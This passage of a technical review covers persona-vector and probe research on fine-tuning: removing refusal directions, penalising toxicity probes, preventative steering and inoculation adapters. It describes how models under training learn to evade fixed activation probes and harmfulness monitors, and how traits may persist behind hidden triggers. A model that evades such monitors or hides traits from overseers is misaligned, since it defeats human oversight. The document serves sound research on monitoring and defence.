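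Removal can also appear to fail because the direction is outdated. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied a version of Llama-2-7B trained with adversarial noise in its fourth layer. They expected the noise to spread out the model's representation of refusal. After they removed the direction computed from the ordinary chat model, the noise-trained model still refused more often than the ordinary one. But removing a direction recomputed from the noise-trained model itself left it with a refusal rate of 17%, close to the ordinary model's 20% after its own direction was removed.

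Refusal had become more concentrated. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless prompts, up from 54%. The important direction had changed, so a researcher who tested only the old one would have wrongly concluded that refusal no longer depended on a single direction. The fine-tuned models of Glass and colleagues need to be tested with both the original direction and one computed after training.

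### New routes and existing ones

Even if the old direction no longer carries refusal, training may not have created whatever replaced it, and earlier research on relearning shows how hard this is to determine. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small language models to recognise names in text, then disabled the half of each model's neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. In DistilBERT, the recognition score (F1, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.94 to 0.03. Two epochs of retraining brought it back to 0.92.

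The neurons that responded most to place names had been concentrated in DistilBERT's last layer, and after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. Many of the neurons that came to respond to place names had previously responded to related words. One that had reacted to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" came to react also to "Maltese" and "Damascus". Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to take over the concept, but they caution that the link is weak, since both the responses to place names and the similarity to earlier concepts varied widely. Their method identifies neurons that respond to a concept, but does not show that the model uses them to recognise names.

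In DistilGPT2, disabling the place-name neurons lowered the score only from 0.43 to 0.39, while disabling the same number of random neurons as a control lowered it from 0.44 to 0.22. So the neurons that responded most to place names were not the ones this model's score depended on most. After eight epochs, retraining had repaired both kinds of damage.

Studies of ordinary chat models provide direct evidence of alternative directions for refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search frozen models for directions that induce refusal when added and weaken it when removed. They found several that work independently, meaning that intervening on one leaves the others unaffected. Removing any one of them weakens refusal, so the others do not immediately take over. But each can trigger refusal, and an edit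 to one would leave others that fine-tuning could strengthen.

The small amount of data in the experiment by Glass and colleagues also suggests that the behaviour returned through existing routes. If the refusals in the data caused the recovery, about 260 examples, each seen once, restored around half of the behaviour in the Llama models. Learning to detect harmful requests from scratch would probably take more examples, but the edited models may not have needed to learn this. Abu Shairah and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction from the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B reduced the distance between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts from 76 to 47. The two kinds of prompt remained well separated, so training could have linked refusal to the remaining differences.

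A newly learned behaviour can rely on components the model already used for other tasks. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to infer from examples whether to copy the first or the last symbol of a string. They then trained the models, which had never refused anything, to refuse one of the two tasks. Activation patching showed that refusal relied on components that had already mattered for copying. In models where both tasks had shared one attention pathway, refusal used that pathway too, and the models temporarily refused the other task by mistake.

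The route behind a returned behaviour may therefore be partly old and partly new. An edited chat model may still be able to detect harmful requests and write refusals, and need only a new connection between the two. Adding the fine-tuned model's refusal direction to a copy of the edited model that has not been fine-tuned would test only whether the direction can produce a refusal there. Researchers would also have to measure whether harmful requests activate the direction in that copy. If they do not, fine-tuning supplied the connection.

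A separate test would use the same supervised data to train a model that had never learned to refuse. If that model learned to refuse as quickly as the edited chat models relearned it, their earlier training to refuse would explain little of the recovery.

### How closely refusal resembles a new trait

Refusal is an unusually favourable case for recovery because the models that Glass and colleagues edited had already learned to refuse through extensive training. Before the edit, most of them refused nearly every harmful request. A model has had no such training in a trait that fine-tuning is about to instil, and weak or missing connections could make that trait slower to appear once its main direction is blocked.

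Traits differ in how much a model shows them before fine-tuning. The models that Tang and colleagues fine-tuned already showed some sycophancy or hallucination, so blocking either trait would mean acting on behaviour that was already there. Emergent misalignment starts near zero, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu could induce it by steering single latents in a model that had not been fine-tuned. The parts of the model that produce it evidently exist before any training on bad advice.

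In other ways, it may be easier to instil a new trait than to restore refusal. Refusal has to be selective, because a useful model must tell harmful requests from harmless ones, whereas a constant shift in activations could be enough to make a model sycophantic or misaligned everywhere. The training signal for a new trait can also be far stronger. About one in a thousand OpenOrca answers were refusals, while every example in the finance data trained BLOCK-EM's model towards bad advice.

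## Penalising a toxicity probe during fine-tuning

Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised a set of latents but did not measure them on the misaligned answers that appeared later. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, penalised a probe for toxic language and then tested how well that probe and several others detected toxicity in the trained model. The penalised probe became slightly less accurate, but a new linear probe detected toxicity about as well as before.

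### The probe and its place in the loss

Wehner and Fritz used Gemma-3-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. They chose the version without alignment training because the instruction-tuned one rarely wrote anything toxic. Their prompts asked the model to respond to toxic comments from Civil Comments, a large collection of public online comments.

To train a probe, they had the model answer 500 of these prompts and averaged its activations over the tokens of each answer. A separate text classifier, built on the language model RoBERTa, scored each answer for toxicity from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as toxic. Logistic regression then learned to predict these labels from the averaged activation h̄:

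p = σ(wᵀh̄ + c), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Here p is the estimated probability that the answer is toxic. Wehner and Fritz fitted a probe at every layer and kept the one at layer 20, which separated toxic from non-toxic answers best on validation data.

They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA for one epoch on 10,000 samples from Civil Comments. This imitates a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered internet text without becoming toxic. The probe's output enters the loss directly:

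total loss = language-modelling loss + λp

They set λ to 1 and kept w and c fixed, so only the language model could change. The gradient of the penalty with respect to h̄ is

λp(1 − p)w

Training therefore pushes the activation in the direction opposite to w, which serves as the trait direction. The push weakens as the probe becomes more confident, because the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The squared penalty described earlier, by contrast, pushes harder as the reading grows.

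The model can reduce this penalty without becoming less toxic. If fine-tuning in effect adds the same vector −kw to every activation, p falls for every text, but the difference between toxic and non-toxic texts stays the same. Wehner and Fritz also measured the penalty on the training text but had fitted the probe to the model's own answers, so a lower p on the training text may not mean a lower p on the model's answers.

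### Why one probe needs checking with others

A low score from the penalised probe could mean that the model has become less toxic, or that its activations have changed so that the probe no longer detects its toxicity. Researchers met the same ambiguity when they tried to hide demographic attributes from text classifiers. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a small recurrent network to turn tweets into vectors useful for tasks such as predicting sentiment. At the same time, they trained a second network, the adversary, to predict the author's race from those vectors, and trained the first network to make the adversary fail.

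The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, about what guessing would give. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the first network and trained a new classifier on its vectors, using the same architecture and data as the adversary. This classifier recovered race with 56.0% accuracy. Without an adversary, a new classifier reached 64.5%, so adversarial training had removed some of the information, but less than one would infer from the adversary's accuracy. Using five adversaries at once reduced the new classifier's accuracy only to 54.8%, and with ten the network could no longer learn the main task.

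The adversary kept learning throughout, so it was harder to evade than a fixed probe. But at each step, the first network only had to evade the adversary's current weights. A new classifier trained after the vectors stop changing can find patterns that the adversary missed.

A new classifier can also give misleading results. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-authored, repeated the experiments on gender and age. The new classifiers predicted these attributes above chance on tweets from the original collection but mostly performed close to chance on other Twitter samples, blogs and reviews, so much of what they had recovered was specific to one dataset. The paper did not revisit race, which Elazar and Goldberg's classifier had predicted with 59.7% accuracy on tweets that were not used in the adversarial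 training but came from the same corpus.

Removing such attributes is still difficult. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, used independently trained probes to test several removal methods and concluded that most well-known ones fail. Even with the most effective method, probes could detect patients' sex from the representations of chest X-rays, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64, down from 0.98.

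Wehner and Fritz therefore compared three sets of probes after fine-tuning:

- The training probes are the ones in the loss. If only they get worse, the model has learned to evade those particular probes.
- The held-out probes come from the starting model too, but from separate data, and they never enter the loss. If they also get worse, the activations have changed in a way that affects old probes generally.
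- The retrained probes learn from the activations of the fine-tuned model. If they do badly as well, toxicity has become harder to read with any linear probe.

A run without the penalty needs the same comparison, because a fixed probe can lose accuracy even when nobody trains against it. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning on a coding task lowered a fixed probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792.

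### What AUC measures

Wehner and Fritz report each probe's AUC (called AUROC earlier, for erased concepts), which is the chance that the probe scores a random toxic example above a random non-toxic one. If three toxic answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three non-toxic answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the toxic answer scores higher in eight of the nine pairs. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

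AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If training halved all six scores, the AUC would still be 0.89, but a monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.5 would never raise an alarm. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives a real example. Its probe assigns positive scores to problems whose answers can be derived from the information given. After reinforcement learning, problems without a derivable answer averaged between +2 and +13 in ten runs, so the original cutoff at zero would misclassify a typical one. Problems with a derivable answer still averaged +22 to +27, so the probe could separate the two groups with a higher cutoff.

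### Supervised fine-tuning with the penalty

Before fine-tuning, 22% of the model's answers to 100 test prompts were toxic. The table gives the results after fine-tuning. In the ten-probe run, Wehner and Fritz penalised one probe at a time and cycled through all ten. For the run without a penalty, "training probes" refers to the probes penalised in the other runs.

| Penalty | Toxicity rate | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
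|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The penalty may not have reduced toxicity. The rates 0.38 and 0.35 differ by three answers in 100, and the standard error of the difference is about seven answers in 100 if the two sets of answers are independent. Wehner and Fritz also ran each condition with only one random seed, and they warn that the results are noisy. In separate runs, fine-tuning without a penalty gave a rate of 0.40 instead of 0.38. The penalised runs used values of λ from 1 to 1,000 and three ways of combining ten probes, and the rates ranged from 0.32 to 0.42 without falling steadily as λ rose. In BLOCK-EM, by contrast, a hundredfold increase in λ sharply reduced misalignment.

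The AUCs suggest that the model learned to evade the fixed probe slightly. With one probe in the loss, that probe ranked 5.8% of pairs wrongly, compared with 2.6% without the penalty. The fall in AUC was mostly specific to the penalised probe, since the held-out probes fell by only 0.010 and the retrained ones did slightly better than in the unpenalised run. The ten-probe run supports this less clearly, because its training and held-out probes fell by similar amounts, 0.016 and 0.014. Even without a penalty, the two sets of old probes differed by 0.017, so the penalised probe's fall of 0.032 in a single run is modest evidence.

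The evidence that toxicity stayed linearly readable is stronger. The retrained probes scored 0.957 and 0.973, about as high as the 0.958 in the run without a penalty. Nothing here suggests that training hid toxicity in a form that only nonlinear probes can recover, as can happen after linear erasure.

Wehner and Fritz think that fine-tuning lowered the probe's scores overall while leaving toxic and non-toxic examples in mostly the same order, so a lower cutoff would restore most of the accuracy. Adding a constant vector to the activations would have this effect. But lowering every score equally leaves AUC unchanged, so if the fall from 0.974 to 0.942 is real, training must also have changed the order of some examples.

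They also say that toxicity remained separable along slightly different directions. Comparing the weights of the old and retrained probes would not confirm this, because probes can differ greatly even before fine-tuning. Ten probes trained on different samples from the starting model had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, or an angle of about 75 degrees. Many directions therefore predicted toxicity, and a push along one would have moved the readings on the others only a quarter as far on average.

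This result does not show that toxicity moved to other representations. The model behaved toxically after training, but the penalised probe could still rank examples well, and Wehner and Fritz did not remove its direction to see whether the model remained toxic. The simplest explanation is that the penalty was too weak or too easy to satisfy, and toxicity mostly stayed where it was.

### Using the probe only to rank responses

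In a second set of experiments, Wehner and Fritz kept the probe out of the loss. The starting model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and the probe scored each one. The response with the lowest score became the preferred one (y⁺ below), and the response with the highest became the rejected one (y⁻). They then used 70% of these pairs to train the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss for a pair is

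loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here π is the probability the model in training gives a response, π₀ is the probability the starting model gives it, and β was 0.1. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Shifting the probe's input activations does not in itself lower the loss, because the responses were ranked before training began.

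*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same principle to reinforcement learning. It trains a model to write tasks and rewards each task using a probe on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model can increase its reward only by writing different tasks. In both methods, training still favours any bad response that the probe mistakenly scores well.

For comparison, Wehner and Fritz also ranked responses with the RoBERTa text classifier. The starting model's toxicity rate in these experiments was 0.23.

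| Ranking by | Toxicity rate | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Toxicity fell with all three rankings, and the training probes kept their accuracy. The comparison favoured the text classifier, because it also measured the toxicity of the final answers. The reductions with the probes are also uncertain. Eight or nine fewer toxic answers out of 100 is only about one and a half standard errors, again treating the answers as independent, and there was only one seed.

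Wehner and Fritz suggest that a gradient through the probe lets the model learn to evade it directly, whereas preference training encourages the model to keep the features the probe uses, because those features distinguish preferred from rejected responses. The first claim follows from the two losses, but the second is more speculative. In DPO, the probe's scores determine which response is preferred, but the loss doesn't use the activations behind those scores, so the model could learn to avoid toxic responses without keeping those features.

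The low AUCs after ranking with the text classifier are inconclusive because that model gave the fewest toxic answers, and having fewer toxic examples makes it harder to train a probe and to measure its AUC precisely. The supervised and preference experiments also used different data. The first trained the model to reproduce toxic comments, and the second trained it to prefer its own less toxic responses. Adding the differentiable penalty to the DPO runs, with the same pairs, would show whether the gradient through the probe causes the evasion.

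Wehner and Fritz also acknowledge that it is uncertain whether preference training stops the model from representing toxic responses internally or only from writing them. A probe that still detects toxicity is useful for monitoring, but its accuracy does not show which of these has happened.

### Fixed and updated probes in larger models

Other studies have found that models can learn to evade monitors that read their activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests fixed probes on larger models, including Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B with its refusal direction removed. The experimenters trained these models to lower a harmfulness probe's scores on their own responses, with a KL penalty to limit other changes. The probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

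In these runs, the activations for harmful and harmless responses shifted together in the direction opposite the probe's weight vector. The harmful ones crossed the probe's fixed cutoff, but the two groups remained separable. New linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. The original probe failed because its fixed cutoff no longer worked, not because harmfulness had moved to a different representation. This is the constant shift described above, at a larger scale and with a much stronger effect on the probe.

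Updating the probe after every training step reduced harmfulness substantially, since a shift that avoided the old probe's penalty no longer avoided the new one's. So a gradient through a probe can change behaviour if the probe is updated as the model changes. However, some of the improvement came from broken text, which made up a large share of the answers, particularly from Mistral. In Qwen3-14B, updated linear probes for dishonesty raised an honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63, and the answers stayed coherent.

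Linear probes could still detect harmfulness after training with updated probes. The experimenters also tested new probes on datasets not used in training, as Barrett and colleagues recommend. On one of these datasets, the AUROCs for harmfulness were 0.93 to 0.99, compared with 0.95 and 0.98 in the starting models. However, the main tests used existing harmful and harmless texts, so they show that a trained model still distinguishes such texts when it reads them. They are weaker evidence that a probe would detect harmful answers the model writes itself.

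## Supplying the trait direction during training instead of removing it

If the training data reward a trait, blocking one direction doesn't change that, and the model can still lower its loss by learning the trait through another route. Preventative steering adds the trait direction to the activations during fine-tuning, so the weights should need to learn less of the trait. In principle, this protects against every route, including ones nobody has found. Experiments support part of this argument, but at the strengths that work best, steering does more than remove the incentive to learn the trait, and some of the trait usually remains.

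### How preventative steering works

Grant and colleagues describe a typical run, using the "evil" persona vector of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They attach a LoRA to the model and freeze everything else, including the vector. For each training example, the model runs as usual up to layer 20, where the researchers add αv to the activation at every token. The later layers continue from the result, the loss compares the model's predictions with the training text, and backpropagation updates the LoRA. After three epochs, they discard the vector and test the model without it.

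Here v keeps its original length, so α = 2 adds twice the average difference between evil and ordinary answers. Strengths from different studies are not directly comparable because some researchers add a vector at one layer and others at every layer.

If the added vector makes the cruel words in a training answer more likely, the error shrinks, and so does the gradient in every weight that could have produced those words. This is why, in the toy model, adding exactly the right amount of the vector stopped even an unknown second route from learning.

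For this to work in a real model, the vector has to produce the trait found in the data, at about the right strength. The model must also still behave well after the vector is removed. A model could instead learn to show the trait only when the vector is present.

Removing the gradient along the evil vector at every layer barely slowed learning, and the model still scored 89.6 out of 100 for evil after one epoch. When Grant and colleagues removed the same gradient and also steered, the score was 43.2. Neither run had a direct gradient along the vector, so steering must have reduced what the model learned through other routes. With the gradient intact, steering lowered the score to 23.6, so part of its effect does depend on the vector's own direction. These results match the argument's prediction, but they would look the same if the model had learned the trait and tied it to the vector's presence.

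### Whether the vector supplies the trait in the data

Steering with an arbitrary vector lowers the score only slightly. After three epochs on the evil data, the model scored about 92 without steering and 33 with the evil vector at a strength of 2. With a random vector of the same length, the score was 98% of the unsteered score, and with a sycophancy vector scaled to that length, it was 95%.

When Qwen3-4B answered prompts meant to bring out evil, nearly all of its 1,000 responses were refusals and none counted as evil, so the vector computed from them separated refusals from normal answers. Training with that vector did not prevent the trait. Grant and colleagues then ran Qwen3-4B on evil and ordinary answers written by a larger model and computed a new vector from Qwen3-4B's activations. Adding this vector to the model before training produced an evil score of 42.8, and using it during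 training reduced the final score from 90.4 to 42.2. A persona vector can therefore fail because the model never showed the trait in the responses used to compute the vector.

However, a vector does not seem to need to produce the trait on its own to reduce it after training. A vector for talking like a pirate had almost no effect when added to the untrained Qwen3-4B, yet adding it at the same strength during training cut the trait score after training from 95.2 to 2.5. The vector may have worked by changing the gradient. Before training, the pirate data pushed activations towards the pirate vector, and adding the vector reversed that push.

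Steering failed most clearly on hallucination. In Qwen3-4B, the hallucination data pushed activations slightly away from the hallucination vector from the start, at all five layers tested. Training still raised the trait score to 99.2 without steering and 98.5 with it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the data pushed activations towards the vector and steering reversed this, but even at a strength of 9 the score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

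These failures could occur without the trait moving. If training can teach a model to hallucinate without pushing it towards its hallucination vector, then training mainly uses other representations even when nothing is blocked. In that case, the trait did not move, because the researchers chose a direction that training did not need. The gradient measurements come from the untrained model, however, so the vector may have become more important later.

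### How much to add

In the evil experiment, supplying the vector matched the data best, measured by training loss, at a strength of 0.75. Even at a strength of 1, the model still learned to score 63. One vector at one layer apparently supplies only part of what is needed to fit the data, and the remaining error can still train other routes.

Higher strengths suppress the trait better, but they no longer make the training answers easier to predict. At a strength of 2, adding the vector before any training raised the average loss on those answers from 3.70 to 3.97, about as much as a random vector of the same length did. The usual explanation, that the vector accounts for the trait and leaves nothing to learn, is therefore incomplete. The extra strength creates an error in the opposite direction, and training changes the model to reduce that error. Grant and colleagues note that they averaged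 the loss over all the words in an answer, so the vector might still make the cruel words more likely.

Supplying the trait direction during training also removes traits a model already has. When a model that scored 91.7 for evil was trained further on the same data, steering at a strength of 2 lowered its score by 61 points compared with continued training alone. The final score depended on the steering strength and hardly at all on whether the model had started out evil. When the data do not call for a trait, supplying any amount of its direction overcorrects. In the work that introduced preventative steering, adding a sycophancy or hallucination vector while training on sound medical answers reduced the trait from its normal level to about zero.

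Too much steering also prevents useful learning. Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capital letters, so that the training data combined a harmful trait with a harmless style.

| Strength | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

At a strength of 1, steering removes a third of the trait, and the model still learns almost all of the style. At strengths high enough to bring the evil score below 20, the model mostly fails to learn the style as well. A developer who looked only at the evil score would think the strongest setting was best.

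### Dependence on the vector

An evil vector has no obvious connection to letter case, so it is odd that steering with it during training prevents the model from learning to use capitals. The model may learn to use them only in combination with the vector, and stop when the vector is removed. Alternatively, strong steering may disrupt learning. Adding the vector back to the trained model would distinguish these explanations, because the capitals would return only in the first case. It would also show how much of the trait the model had learned to produce when the vector is present.

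The failure of random vectors shows that a model does not attach what it learns to just any unusual signal present. But the system prompt does matter. Grant and colleagues trained and tested their models with a short system prompt. When they tested the steered model with Qwen's default prompt instead, its evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8, while the unsteered model's fell by only 6.7 points. Most of the trait that remained in the steered model was therefore tied to the training prompt, and testing only with the default prompt would have made steering look almost completely successful.

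The weights also adapt to the vector. When measured with the vector switched off, the steered model's average reading on the evil direction fell from −22.8 to −30.2 during training and then levelled off. Meanwhile, the gradient towards evil, also measured without the vector, became more than twice as well aligned with the evil direction. If a developer removed the vector and continued training on the same data, the model would probably start learning the trait at once. Preventative steering protects a model while it trains with the vector, and there is no reason to expect that protection to last through later training without it.

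### New facts and hallucination

Every answer in the evil and hallucination datasets exhibits the trait. Developers more often have useful data that encourage a trait as a side effect. To test preventative steering on such data, researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. They wrote 20 question-and-answer versions of each fact and tested the model with a new wording. The model can make the training answers more likely either by learning the facts or by becoming more willing to state things it does not know.

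Before training, the model answered about 6% of the questions correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 93% but also made the model hallucinate more on other questions. The experimenters then compared two uses of the hallucination vector, each at the strength that returned hallucination to its original level.

| Use of the hallucination vector | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
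| Added during training, then removed | 79% |
| Subtracted from the trained model while it answers | 37% |

Subtracting the vector at inference suppresses the willingness to make unsupported claims, and apparently much of the new knowledge too. It also damaged general knowledge, which preventative steering during training did not. Preventative steering still caused a 14-point drop, so it did not completely separate the facts from the trait.

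Preventative steering controlled hallucination in the fact experiment, although it failed on the datasets of hallucinated answers. That fits the toy model, in which a trait is easier to keep out when the model can fit the data through a narrow route that doesn't involve the trait. The facts provide such a route, while deliberately false answers to general questions provide a much weaker one. But the fact experiment also steered at every layer, whereas Grant and colleagues steered at one, which could explain some of the difference. The fact experiment measured only behaviour, so it does not show whether another representation came to carry any of the suppressed hallucination.

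### Comparison with CAFT and inoculation adapters

An inoculation adapter can supply a trait in more detail than a single vector, which adds the same thing to every token. Riché and colleagues train one LoRA on data that show only the unwanted trait, then freeze it and leave it attached while a second LoRA learns the task. At deployment they remove the first and keep the second. The first LoRA acts in many parts of the model and responds to its input, so it should match the trait in the training data more closely than a fixed vector can. In most of their experiments, attaching it did lower the loss at the start of training.

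They compared this method with preventative steering, CAFT and other defences in nine setups. Each dataset taught a trait to keep and a trait to avoid. In one, the training answers were in French and gave dangerous advice about extreme sports, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming generally misaligned.

The original CAFT method compares a model before and after it has learned the task data, and a person or a language model decides which of the changed directions belong to the unwanted concept. Riché and colleagues instead compared the model with and without the inoculation adapter. At three layers, they took the five directions along which the activations differed most. A language model read the passages that activated each direction most strongly and scored how closely the direction matched the unwanted trait. CAFT then projected out only the directions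 that scored at least 70 out of 100.

Averaged over the nine setups, the plain adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but reduced the wanted one more than preventative steering did. A second version adds learned gates that control how much of the adapter is used on each token. It preserved about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted one more. A third version, whose gates also turn down the task LoRA when the adapter is active, preserved more of the wanted trait than preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted one about as well. CAFT's trade-off between the two traits was worse than the best of these.

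The ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals are wide and results varied a lot between setups. Riché and colleagues say they cannot draw firm conclusions beyond the nine setups they tested. Their choice of settings, if anything, favoured steering, since in four setups they reported the best of three steering vectors but trained only one plain adapter. Preventative steering also ranked below BLOCK-EM's own method in the comparison described earlier, which used different data.

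CAFT's weaker average could have occurred because training found ways around the projection. The selected directions may also have missed part of the trait, or the projection may have removed something the wanted trait needed. The published results cannot separate these explanations, because nobody examined how the models trained with CAFT represented the trait.

A control experiment supports the idea that what is supplied during training has to match the trait. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size had almost no effect. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait helped in some setups, though much less than one trained on the matching trait, and it also reduced the wanted trait. Riché and colleagues think the models may have learned to show both traits only when that adapter was attached. The same dependence could also affect steering.

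### Traits that a prompt cannot bring out

Three of the nine setups used unwanted traits that the starting model would not or could not show on request.

- Llama-3.1-70B learned to answer in French through a letter-shifting cipher. The experimenters wanted it to learn French and not the cipher.
- Qwen2.5-7B learned from hateful answers in capital letters. They wanted it to learn the capitals only.
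- A base version of Gemma-2-27B, which had no training in following instructions, learned from sycophantic answers in capital letters. Again they wanted only the capitals.

These cases are difficult for preventative steering because the usual procedure computes a vector from answers that show the trait, and here every pair of answers failed the quality filter. Riché and colleagues instead used the pairs that differed most in their trait scores, even if neither answer clearly showed the trait. Preventative steering worked in two of the three setups. It failed on the base model, where only the inoculation adapters reduced sycophancy, and only partly. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these setups, and CAFT was slightly better.

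Its success with the cipher is hard to explain as supplying the trait, because a constant vector can hardly encode French text letter by letter, especially a vector derived from answers in which the model could not use the cipher. The model may have learned to use the cipher only when the vector was present. If so, it might still have the ability at deployment, though no ordinary prompt would bring it out. Testing the trained model with the vector restored would settle this, and the test would matter more for a dangerous capability than for a cipher.

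Inoculation adapters raise the same concern. Riché and colleagues tested for it with prompts that resemble a request for the trait without asking for it, such as an instruction *not* to be malicious. Models trained with inoculation prompts often showed the unwanted trait in response to these prompts. The researchers found no new triggers of this kind for the plain adapter in the three main setups they tested, but they found several for the version with gates on both LoRAs. An automated search for harmful prompts also found nothing new for the plain adapter. These tests used only prompts and did not involve reattaching the adapter to see what the model had learned to do with it.

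### Changes in refusal

Steering one trait can alter another. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sycophantic answers while adding the sycophancy vector at a range of strengths. At the highest strength, sycophancy was 27.9%, down from at least 89% without steering. The answers remained coherent and general knowledge was about the same. But the model complied with 11.9% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, up from 8.2%. On XSTest, compliance with unsafe requests fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Each figure comes from a single run without a confidence interval, so the rise on HarmBench could be partly noise.

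The effects of hallucination vectors were too large to dismiss in this way. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering cut the share of HarmBench requests that the model fulfilled from 72.3% to 4.4%, even though most of the hallucination remained. Much of this drop may have been restored refusal, which fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened. The result still shows that a vector computed for one trait can affect refusal more than the trait itself.

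In the Llama experiment, sycophancy fell and refusal also changed. The change in refusal is a side effect and not in itself relocation, which would mean that other representations carry the remaining sycophancy. Refusal most likely changed because the sycophancy vector overlaps with features that influence refusal, so training adjusts those features when it compensates for the vector. This overlap would affect refusal even if no other representation carried sycophancy.

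### What carries the trait that remains

The evil experiment comes closest to suggesting relocation under preventative steering. At a steering strength of 2, 30% of the finished model's answers still scored 50 or more for evil. Yet Grant and colleagues found that when this model processed the evil training text, its reading on the evil vector was 7.0 units below the original model's. The model trained without steering read 5.7 units above the original. A monitor that looked for high readings would have rated the steered model as less evil than the original, whose answers scored zero for evil.

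This could not happen in the toy model, because too much supply turns the trait negative on every route at once. A real vector only partly matches the data, so training can push the reading on the vector down to offset the excess while also teaching the model other aspects of the trait that the vector did not supply. The low reading might even hide some of what the model has learned, if a push away from the evil vector partly cancels a signal on another route.

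But the measurements don't establish this, because they are averages over the training text, and the reading could be higher when the model writes its own evil answers. Nobody has removed the vector's direction from the steered model to see whether the evil answers persist. No published study appears to have searched for the trait elsewhere in a preventatively steered model, so the claim that supplying a direction causes less relocation than blocking it rests on evidence from behaviour and gradients.

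Researchers could first raise the steered model's reading back to the original model's level and score its answers again. If the answers became more evil, the low reading had been suppressing a trait that the model represented elsewhere. To find a candidate for that other representation, researchers could then compute a new persona vector from the steered model's own evil and harmless answers and project out the old direction. They could test the candidate by adding and removing it.

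## What a persona vector can show after its direction has been blocked

Researchers learn what a reading on a persona vector means from models that were not trained against that vector. Blocking the vector's direction makes training act on the reading itself, so a flat reading afterwards may show only that the block controlled the reading. Researchers need other measurements to find out what happened to the trait.

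### Monitoring ordinary fine-tuning

To track a trait, a developer computes v from the starting model, runs a fixed set of prompts through the model at each checkpoint, and compares the average activation h̄ with the starting one:

Δ = vᵀh̄(checkpoint) − vᵀh̄(start)

A positive Δ suggests that the trait has grown. To say by how much, the developer needs calibration runs in which someone has also scored the model's behaviour.

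Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, calibrated a monitor of this kind on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They then fine-tuned the models on several datasets, including insecure code and bad medical advice. Every 10 training steps, they took readings on 115 neutral prompts, just before the model began its answer. They fitted a regression to predict the share of misaligned answers from the seven values of Δ, and the monitor raised an alarm when the prediction exceeded 6%.

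They tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from three new datasets. The true rate was above 6% at 217 of them.

| Input to the monitor | Regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms at safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits | Linear (ridge) | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| "Evil" persona vector | Linear (ridge) | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the whole activation shift | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% |

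The evil vector caught nearly all the dangerous checkpoints but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. The seven traits did clearly better than the evil vector only when the regression could combine them nonlinearly. The choice of directions also mattered, since seven random directions missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints.

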